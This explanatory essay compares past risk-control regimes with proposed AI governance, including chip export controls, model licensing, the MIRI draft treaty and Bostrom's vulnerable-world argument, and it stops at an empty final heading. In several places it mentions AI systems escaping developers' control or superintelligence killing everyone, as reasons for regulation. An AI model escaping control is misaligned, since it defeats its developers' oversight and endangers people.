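# Risk-control regimes that caused harm, and what they suggest for AI governance

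## Four past control regimes and the AI controls now proposed

A control regime is a set of rules, institutions and enforcement with which governments try to reduce a particular danger. Examples include the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s and the treaties and inspections that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Some regimes have prevented a great deal of harm, some have caused a great deal, and a few have done both. Their record matters now because legislators, companies and scientists are proposing regimes for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some of the proposals draw openly on nuclear arms control.

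The most sweeping proposal is a worldwide halt to the largest training runs, the long computations on many thousands of specialised chips that produce the most capable AI models. A model has to be trained before it can escape its developers' control, help a terrorist make a pathogen or give one government a decisive military lead, so a single rule would address all these dangers. But governments would have to enforce it. If a nuclear-armed state kept training, the others could let the halt collapse or attack its data centres, and an attack would risk a war between great powers. To rule out secret training, governments would need to monitor chips, electricity and perhaps researchers, and a later government could turn that surveillance on its opponents. A halt might therefore work as its supporters intend and still lead to war or lasting oppression. How likely that is depends on how risk-control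 regimes go wrong, and four past regimes have long records.

### The four cases

In 1920 the United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks. Supporters blamed drink for poverty, domestic violence and workplace accidents. Drinkers turned to smugglers and gangs, whose spirits were sometimes poisonous, and the country repealed the ban in 1933. Most governments have kept bans on heroin, cocaine and other drugs for far longer. These bans rest on similar fears and have also left the trade to criminals.

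The danger in the nuclear case was that many countries would get the bomb. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* recounts that in 1960 John F. Kennedy, then running for president, warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have it by the end of 1964. The regime around the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, controls the enriched uranium and plutonium that bombs need, and inspectors check that civilian plants do not divert them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. The trouble is that the treaty lets five states keep their arsenals while they negotiate towards disarmament, but forbids everyone else to acquire one. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left.

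After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, sent inspectors and kept up economic sanctions. Western governments feared that Saddam Hussein would rebuild the programmes. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, claiming that he still had such weapons. They did not find the stockpiles they had described, and the war and the violence that followed killed more than a hundred thousand people.

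After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government feared another attack on the same scale and introduced controls aimed more at people than at any product. Congress gave the police and intelligence agencies wider powers to collect records, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, secretly collected the telephone records of millions of Americans. These included the records of people who were not suspected of anything, and the collection continued for years after the emergency.

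### Four kinds of harm

Displacement happens when a restricted activity moves to other suppliers, products or places. It often continues in worse hands or in a more dangerous form, as when a brewery closes and a bootlegger takes over its customers. Leakage happens when controlled goods or knowledge reach people whom the rules bar from having them. It is a failure to prevent the original danger rather than a harm caused by the control. A Chinese company that smuggles in an American chip is an example of leakage, while one that turns to a Chinese chip instead is an example of displacement, because its demand has moved to another product.

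A control regime is unequal when it burdens some parties while others keep the technology it forbids or write its rules. The excluded parties lose the technology's benefits. They also have less reason to comply, which may weaken the regime.

Enforcement goes wrong when the authorities punish or attack someone over a breach that never happened. They may be honestly mistaken, or they may be using the claimed breach as a pretext for something they wanted to do for other reasons. The two are hard to tell apart afterwards because the difference lies in what the enforcers believed, and the people targeted suffer the same either way. Good verification, which means checking by inspection, measurement or intelligence whether a party keeps to the rules, can expose a false claim if the enforcers are willing to accept the findings.

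The ratchet is the tendency of powers to grow in an emergency and shrink only partly afterwards. An emergency power may be justified while the danger lasts. The harm comes from the part that outlasts the danger, or that officials have meanwhile put to other uses.

### Which harms belong to the regime

Harm that occurs while a regime is in force may have been caused by the control itself. During Prohibition, the US government required manufacturers to add poison to industrial alcohol, and people who drank it died. Giving up a control can also cause harm. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the 2015 agreement that capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent, and Iran later enriched to 60 percent. Other harms would have happened without the regime. All five states whose arsenals the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts had tested a bomb before it opened for signature in 1968, so the treaty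 did not create their advantage over other states.

Sorting harms in this way requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the regime. Judging how much credit a regime deserves requires the same estimate. The 20 nuclear powers Kennedy warned of never appeared, but the treaty does not deserve all the credit. AI Safety Fundamentals' compilation also cites security alliances, which gave countries such as Japan less reason to want their own bomb. Counterfactuals are always uncertain, and people on both sides of an argument tend to choose the one that suits them.

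### Controls on chips and compute

Between early October and early December 2026 the United States tightened its binding controls on AI chips, while its controls on AI models stayed voluntary. Advanced chips are the obvious chokepoint, a scarce input through which a government can control a whole activity. Washington has restricted their export to China since October 2022, though it has since allowed limited licensed sales of one Nvidia chip, the H200. The rules covered only shipments, so Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in Southeast Asian data centres. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts such remote access at a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

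On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict this practice with a rule that took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company from China or another listed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That unit combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. That is tiny compared with the clusters on which the leading companies train their models. Chips already installed can also require a licence if their owner starts to serve such customers. Operators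 who already serve them have 90 days to obtain one.

Under the same rule, exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The department also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that was never enforced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to add stricter chip controls to the year-end defence bill, after allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped supply restricted chips to China. Megaspeed denies diverting any chips. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures against the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

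Monitoring of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, is growing out of these export rules. Exporters must now keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre will not supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. US authorities have also reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). These measures help to establish where chips are and who uses them. A halt to large training runs would require evidence of what the chips are computing, which is harder to get.

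### Controls on models

Licensing would mean that a developer needs a government's permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. The United States has no such requirement. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before they share it with other trusted partners, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. Members of Congress have put forward several stricter schemes:

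- The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November, would make developers submit covered models to the NSA before release. The agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations. If it missed the deadline, they could release the model.
- The Ban Superintelligence Act goes much further. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a new federal department that would issue permits for "advanced" AI work, define that word itself and have full access to companies' data centres. The worst offenders would face 20 years in prison.
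- Representative Pramila Jayapal wants companies to hold a federal charter, as national banks do, and to renew it every ten years. Her plan is still a framework and not a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

The elections of 3 November improved the prospects of such bills, since Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. But Trump remains president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

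For now the main American instrument for controlling AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and a co-founder of OpenAI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) Each company promises four layers of control: safeguards that monitor its models in training and in use, an internal team that checks the safeguards, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is not a law, and it names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Its text says the measures may later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

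The accord had no deadlines in October. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on some, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. The companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a first review by the board committees by 31 January. Nobody has announced a penalty for missing these dates.

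Nearly every plan includes outside evaluators, but the plans differ on what powers to give them. Under the accord, a company hires its own. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill in which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review each large developer regularly and report any imminent grave risk within 72 hours. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Gottheimer thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has some of both,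 and on 11 October the Trump administration stopped blocking American companies from giving the institute early access to their models.

### Agreements between states

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in late September to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. On 11 November *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue now existed and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. When Trump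 and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but announced no breakthrough.

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries went further and called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a registry of serious security incidents. They also want developers to keep such models off external networks at first, as CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not. He attributes the recent incidents mainly to bad engineering. A few days before the scientists' call, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI.

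The proposed body would set standards and keep records. So far, plans for a treaty restricting who may build advanced AI have come mostly from scholars. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. Emery-Xu and colleagues return to a 1946 American plan under which a UN authority would have owned every uranium mine and every plant that made bomb material. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes a milder arrangement in which member states would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together withhold chips from countries that stayed out. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence, arguing that rivals who can sabotage each other's data centres will not try to dominate.

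A treaty to halt large training runs would need both the United States and China. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes global regulation of AI, according to a short EconoTimes report, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

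## The view that strict AI controls would repeat past harms

Some researchers think, based on the history of earlier controls, that strict controls on AI would do more damage than they prevent. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, have argued this at the greatest length. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and under human control. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the same of AI, leaving military uses aside. They wrote a second essay for the institute in 2026, after the journalist Derek Thompson concluded that AI is abnormal and that the government needs "extraordinary" regulations to deal with it.

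### What makes a control extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan thought Thompson had left the word "extraordinary" vague, so they gave three marks of an extraordinary intervention. First, it tends to be precautionary, meaning the government restricts an activity because it expects harm, before anyone has shown that the harm occurs. Second, it limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible. For example, a ban on releasing a model burdens the company that built it and everyone who would have used it honestly, although the harm would come from a few criminals. Third, it bypasses the normal process of government, through an emergency declaration or an executive order. An intervention may have one or more of these marks, and the more it has, the stronger the case for it must be.

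By these standards, the training permits in the proposed Ban Superintelligence Act are precautionary restrictions on developers, but Congress would at least have to vote for them. Kapoor and Narayanan consider American export controls on chips a modest intervention. They also consider voluntary pre-release testing mild, and think it could give defenders more time to prepare.

This worry comes from how governments treated earlier technologies. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to spread any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted encryption software, which now protects online banking and shopping, until court rulings and executive action undid the restrictions. The bomb-making bill mainly supports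 going through Congress, since the ordinary legislative process removed its excesses before it became law.

### Why a single chokepoint is brittle

AI nonproliferation policies try to keep dangerous AI capabilities in few hands through measures such as export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Kapoor and Narayanan object that such policies leave society relying on one barrier. The barrier around nuclear weapons was strong because enriched uranium is hard to get. Knowledge of how to build AI models is already widespread, and many organisations publish their code, data and training methods. Training is expensive, but a rich state can easily afford it, and the cost falls as algorithms and hardware improve. By 2026, they estimated that the best models were at most a few months ahead of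 those anyone can get.

If somebody steals a model's parameters, or a rival finds a much cheaper way to train one, a society that has relied on the barrier will be unprepared. Even while the barrier holds, a few companies would supply most of the models. A flaw in one model could then affect thousands of products, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread across many computers in the 2000s. Only those companies' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

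Controls inside the model have a different weakness, which Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate with phishing, where a criminal tricks an employee into giving away a password. The attacker may ask a model to summarise someone's public posts and then to write a persuasive email. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the second does not show whether the email is for fraud or marketing. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the message.

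### Why restrictions would keep growing

Kapoor and Narayanan expect a government that takes nonproliferation seriously to find each control insufficient. If it restricts chips, dangerous capabilities can still spread through open-weight models and paid online access, so it has to restrict those too. That requires a licensing system with lasting authority over which models companies may release, and perhaps over which research anyone may publish. They ask supporters of strict controls to say in advance where they would stop, including whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or limit the movement of researchers between countries. If supporters cannot name a limit, Kapoor and Narayanan think demands for control will keep rising. AI is also unlikely to be the last powerful digital technology, and each new one would invite more controls.

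Leakage drives this expansion, so unlike the ratchet, it needs no emergency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of export controls on chips. The Biden administration began with strict controls on a narrow range of products, which it called a "small yard, high fence". Chips still reached China by illegal and half-legal routes. Within about two years, the administration had moved to regulate large data centres, chip exports and the use of leading models worldwide.

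Later events only partly fit the prediction. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to remote access, which Chinese companies had used to get around them, but it also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide scheme.

### Resilience as the alternative

Resilience policies strengthen society's ability to withstand and recover from harm instead of restricting the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan sort them into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. The second builds the expertise that governments and researchers need. The third prepares for particular dangers through early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth spreads AI widely, through competition and open models, so that defenders have it too.

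Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is cybersecurity. In the internet's early years, worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying outsiders who reported flaws, improving their browsers and operating systems, and getting better at patching, rather than by restricting access to computers. Programs that search for flaws automatically have been better than human experts for years, and anyone can download them. They are now used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan want the same effort for schools, hospitals and power grids, which lack the capacity to defend themselves. Against biological attacks, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs these with or without AI's help.

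Resilience and control overlap more than this suggests. A law requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders would burden companies that have done nothing wrong, because of an attack that has not happened. It would have two of the three features of an extraordinary intervention, and it would work through a chokepoint. But the burden would be light, and it would fall on a step the attacker can hardly avoid.

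### Controls built into chips

Dean Ball objects to proposals to build controls into AI chips. A small extra processor could report a chip's location or, more ambitiously, examine what the chip is computing and stop malicious uses. Ball argues that this would put a government-mandated security weakness into every advanced AI chip and, at worst, give the state a back door for watching all AI computing. He points to the Chinese hackers who broke into American telecommunications networks, partly through an access point that the law had required for police wiretaps.

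He also thinks such a mechanism could displace AI use into an underground market. People can already run sophisticated models on ordinary computers, and developers have trained modestly sophisticated ones on scattered machines linked over the internet. This is good evidence that users could evade such controls, but weaker evidence that anyone could secretly train a model as capable as the leading companies'. The security objection is much stronger against a chip that inspects computations than against one that reports its location. But a halt to large training runs would require the kind of evidence that inspection provides.

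Ball supports some governance of AI. He thinks the chip controls worked reasonably well, although they also led China to redouble investment in its own chip industry. He accepts that free societies may restrain a technology whose capabilities have only just appeared, and he wants safeguards at the companies that build the leading models. He fears that lawyers, doctors, teachers and other professions would lobby a single government regulator to restrict AI products that compete with them. He proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers who opt in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

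### A global control body

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), a study for the free-market R Street Institute, Adam Thierer criticizes proposals for international controls, responding mainly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that humanity cannot deal with some technologies by trial and error, and one of his remedies is surveillance strong enough to stop destructive acts before they happen.

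Thierer thinks a global regulator would fail because no major power will give up AI while its rivals advance. He says treaties do not solve this because states sign them and cheat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and immediately began a massive secret programme to develop them. He also thinks a regulator with enough power to succeed would be dangerous. Good and bad uses of AI depend on much the same science, so inspectors would have to watch nearly all research. In later writing, he says this would mean accepting a real danger, authoritarian control over computing and science, to avoid a hypothetical one. He adds that enforcement could lead to war, citing a call by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, for governments to consider airstrikes on data centres.

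President Trump's opposition to global regulation of AI fits Thierer's forecast. But Thierer's two objections apply to different bodies. A body that no great power joins could not monitor the world's scientists, and the standards body that 400 scientists proposed in October would not need to monitor them. Thierer grants that international efforts have done some good. The world's nuclear warheads fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, though he says nobody can tell how much of the decline is due to treaties and how much to the cost of the weapons.

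### The argument in steps

These writers differ on details, but the case they make together has six steps:

1. When governments placed extraordinary restrictions on earlier technologies, the costs were high, and governments later dropped some of the restrictions. (Historical)
2. Governments could enforce nuclear controls, up to a point, because bombs depend on a material that is hard to get. (Historical, with a technical reason)
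3. AI has no barrier of that kind. The methods are public, training gets cheaper, and rivals match new models within months. (Technical)
4. Governments that insist on nonproliferation will therefore have to extend their controls from chips to models and then to research. (Prediction)
5. Those powers will weaken competition and defence, invite abuse and drive some AI use underground. (Prediction)
6. Better defences throughout society will prevent much of the same harm at a lower cost. (Prediction, resting partly on the history of cybersecurity)

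This view's conclusion, that governments should put most of their effort into resilience, depends more on its predictions than on the history. Someone can accept its whole account of encryption and uranium and still doubt that AI controls must escalate, or that better defences will be enough.

Even the sceptics disagree about the technical step. Ball writes that frontier AI requires frontier compute, and that the best AI chips are among the hardest goods to make. His view is compatible with Kapoor and Narayanan's, because training a leading model takes a huge number of advanced chips, while running a published model takes far fewer. Chip controls can therefore do more to limit who builds the best models than who uses slightly older ones.

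### What critics reply

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, calls *AI as Normal Technology* one of the wisest things he has read on the subject, but asks what happens if it is wrong. Cars changed the world, but they could not build better versions of themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60 percent chance that AI systems will be able to do so by 2028. If that happens, Thompson writes, capabilities could grow fast enough to strain laws and governments, and the first country to get there might gain a lasting advantage.

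*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) adds that electricity is the wrong comparison, because earlier technologies assisted human thought and AI imitates it. It calls biological weapons the most concrete catastrophic danger, since AI could help a person make a pathogen without escaping anyone's control. Yet it allows that Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusions about resilience may hold even if its other criticisms are right. That is plausible, because their case on misuse relies on defenders gaining more from AI than attackers do, not on slow change. They acknowledge that an attacker, unlike a company, can use a new tool without reorganising anything first.

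A more practical reply is that resilience needs governments to do things they have failed to do. Kapoor and Narayanan concede most of this. Congress would have to pass laws and find money, agencies would have to cooperate, and someone would have to get warnings to thousands of hospitals and local offices. They blame the American government's poor record on its many veto points, and think this is why restrictions that a president can impose alone look attractive. They are therefore comparing resilience done well with control done badly. But poor government performance weakens control too. Ball notes that Congress has underfunded the agency that enforces the chip controls, and that the agency works with outdated computer systems.

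Resilience gives less protection if an AI system escapes human control. Kapoor and Narayanan call a catastrophe of this kind "speculative", meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this. They expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with serious ones, and they think secure infrastructure would help against a rogue system as it does against criminals. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the American armed forces already use AI widely and that competing companies have reason to accept errors.

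Kapoor and Narayanan admit that open models and wide access might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so releasing open models is the hardest part of their programme to reverse if they turn out to be wrong.

The last reply is that a delay of a few months may be useful. Ball estimates that a costly AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. If defenders get each new model first, they can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricted access might help in the short run. The benefit depends on whether defenders use the time, and a few months probably help more in software, where repairs can be quick, than in biology, where laboratories and vaccines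 take longer.

The estimate of a few months also measures how quickly others catch up with leaders who are still advancing. A halt to large training runs would stop the leaders too, so the estimate is a poor guide to how long a halt could last. The falling cost of training is a greater threat to a halt, because it would let more people afford to train the forbidden models.

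## The view that such harms are worth risking to prevent catastrophe

People who want strict controls on AI can accept nearly all of the history that sceptics cite. Prohibition enriched gangsters, and the NSA collected the telephone records of people it did not suspect of anything. But the societies that suffered these harms survived them and could change course, as the United States did when it repealed Prohibition after 13 years. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. On this view, governments should accept some risk of doing serious harm if that greatly lowers the risk of an irreversible catastrophe.

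### One easily made weapon

Nick Bostrom, whose ideas Thierer criticizes, worked out a general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion without uranium or plutonium, using only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not remove glass and metal from the world, and they could not keep the method secret for long because other scientists would rediscover it. Threats of punishment would also fail, since some people would destroy a city whatever happened to them. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide.

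Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing illegal acts, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people and governments have widely varying motives. Bostrom sees little hope of changing the motives. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk from a weapon capable of it by only 5 or 10 percent, since a handful of them could be enough.

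Preventive policing would mean that states watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts to build a catastrophic weapon. Global governance would be needed because a single state that refused to police its citizens would endanger all the others. It would also be needed if governments themselves were the danger, for example because a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first. Bostrom names AI as one possible source of that second danger.

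Bostrom describes what extreme preventive policing might look like. Everyone would wear a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI software would analyse the recordings, and officers would respond to anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 percent of world output. Because it would take years to build and the warning before an attack could be only hours or days, Bostrom thinks governments might have to build it before they knew of any weapon that required it.

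### The dangers Bostrom concedes

Bostrom calls such a system, built but not yet fully used, "turnkey totalitarianism". A despotic government could use it to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it against people with unpopular beliefs. Even without abuse, people who knew that everything was on record might stop saying anything provocative. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If a pernicious ideology or a special interest captured a world government, no other country would be left to show that there was a better way.

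He suggests reducing these dangers by requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, and by showing officials only the information they legitimately need. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might make tyranny less likely if it replaced a worse one that a frightened government would build during a crisis. This responds to worries about the ratchet, but it assumes the careful system would still have its safeguards when the crisis came.

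Bostrom does not conclude that the world should build any of this. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false, and he says the strength of the case for surveillance depends on how probable the hypothesis is. For now he suggests partial measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and tighter checks on the customers of biotechnology suppliers. These are close to what Kapoor and Narayanan propose. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance.

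### A treaty against superintelligence

Supporters of an AI treaty want to act while the dangerous technology is still hard to make. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case for one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Developers train today's systems rather than programming them line by line, so they cannot simply give a system the goals they want. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anyone who builds superintelligence with similar methods will kill everyone, including themselves.

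If that is true, nobody can win the race. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, that leaders who understood the danger would sign a treaty and help enforce it because they feared for their own lives. They concede that a reckless government might go ahead if it thought AI had a 95 percent chance of bringing it wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They say the other powers would then have to deter that government and, as a last resort, use force.

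Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They think humanity could probably survive AI's other dangers, such as mass unemployment, cyberattacks and new biological weapons, but that losing control to AI systems would be permanent.

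Their agreement and the model treaty on the book's website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, share most of their rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, took about four times as many.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are subject to review and monitoring. Smaller runs are free of control.
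- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility.
- Governments must ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research that would defeat the monitoring.

The ban on research is the most unusual rule. Scher and colleagues explain that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that pace, a run small enough to escape all control could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP run within five years. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that controls on chips would have to spread to research, and Scher and colleagues accept this. Their draft partly meets Kapoor and Narayanan's demand that supporters say where they would stop, since it exempts specialised uses such as self-driving cars and would let people keep using existing models.

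The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it after researchers had spent years solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development.

Andrea Miotti, founder of the nonprofit ControlAI, also argues for a moratorium, most recently in an essay that the political scientist Francis Fukuyama published in June 2026. His *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of computation, along with emergency plans and a commitment to avoid an arms race. He called for a ban on systems that could outsmart and overpower humans in the Future of Life Institute's February 2026 podcast *The Case for a Global Ban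 on Superintelligence*, where he also compared the AI industry to the tobacco industry.

### How the proposals limit abuse

The model treaty has the most detailed safeguards. It creates an international agency under a council of 15 states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The agency can inspect a suspected site at short notice only if a majority of the council agrees. It can carry out at most 20 of these inspections a year in any one country, with inspectors whom both the accuser and the accused have approved. Its director can tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Members must protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. Every three years, members review the whole treaty.

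The treaty permits sabotage or military action only when it is necessary and proportionate, and normally only after measures such as sanctions. A state that attacks must say publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. It may not use the threat as a pretext to take territory, change a regime or seize resources. But it needs only "credible evidence" to act, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. The treaty also assumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the agency does not have to prove intent. This makes a false accusation more dangerous.

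Scher and colleagues would start with a council of just the United States and China, each free to gather its own evidence about the other. The two rivals would have good reason to watch each other, and a small council could reach decisions quickly. But the council would be a poor check on abuses that both governments wanted, such as tracking their own dissident scientists. The draft's remaining protections are narrow legal powers, openness and the least intrusive methods of monitoring researchers.

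Miotti's proposed 2023 treaty includes whistleblower protections but leaves the enforcement agency, and so the limits on its power, to later negotiations. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) adds outside audits and a fund for beneficial uses of AI, so that every member would gain something. These additions would reduce the regime's inequality more than they would restrain its enforcers.

### A worked example

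Whether these risks are worth taking depends on how large they are. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose a regime cuts the chance of catastrophe by 60 percent but adds a 3 percent chance of an equally bad outcome, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. If the chance of catastrophe was 10 percent, it falls to 4 percent. Adding the 3 percent gives 7 percent, so the regime helps. If the chance was 1 percent, it falls to 0.4 percent and the total rises to 3.4 percent, so the regime hurts. If the chance was 5 percent, the total stays the same.

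The break-even point is the added risk times how bad the added outcome is compared with the catastrophe, divided by the share of the original risk the regime removes. Here that is 3 percent × 1 ÷ 0.6, or 5 percent. The table shows how the total changes if the added outcome is less bad.

| Chance of catastrophe without the regime | Total if the added outcome is equally bad | Total if it is half as bad | Total if it is a tenth as bad |
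|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 7% | 5.5% | 4.3% |
| Break-even point | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

An outcome counts as less bad if people can reverse it. Suppose the tyranny has a one-in-five chance of lasting forever, which would be as bad as the catastrophe, and is a tenth as bad if people eventually overthrow it. On average it is then 28 percent as bad as the catastrophe, and the regime breaks even at 1.4 percent. The claim that past harms were terrible but recoverable rests on this reasoning.

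Other assumptions make the regime look worse. If it removed only 20 percent of the original risk, the break-even point would be 15 percent. If it were also certain to prevent some medical advances, that loss would count against it even when nothing went wrong. The example also compares the regime only with doing nothing. A milder regime that removed 40 percent of the risk and added half a percentage point would reduce a 10 percent risk to 6.5 percent, slightly below the strict regime's 7 percent. The strict regime does better only when the original risk is above 12.5 percent.

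### Unreliable probabilities

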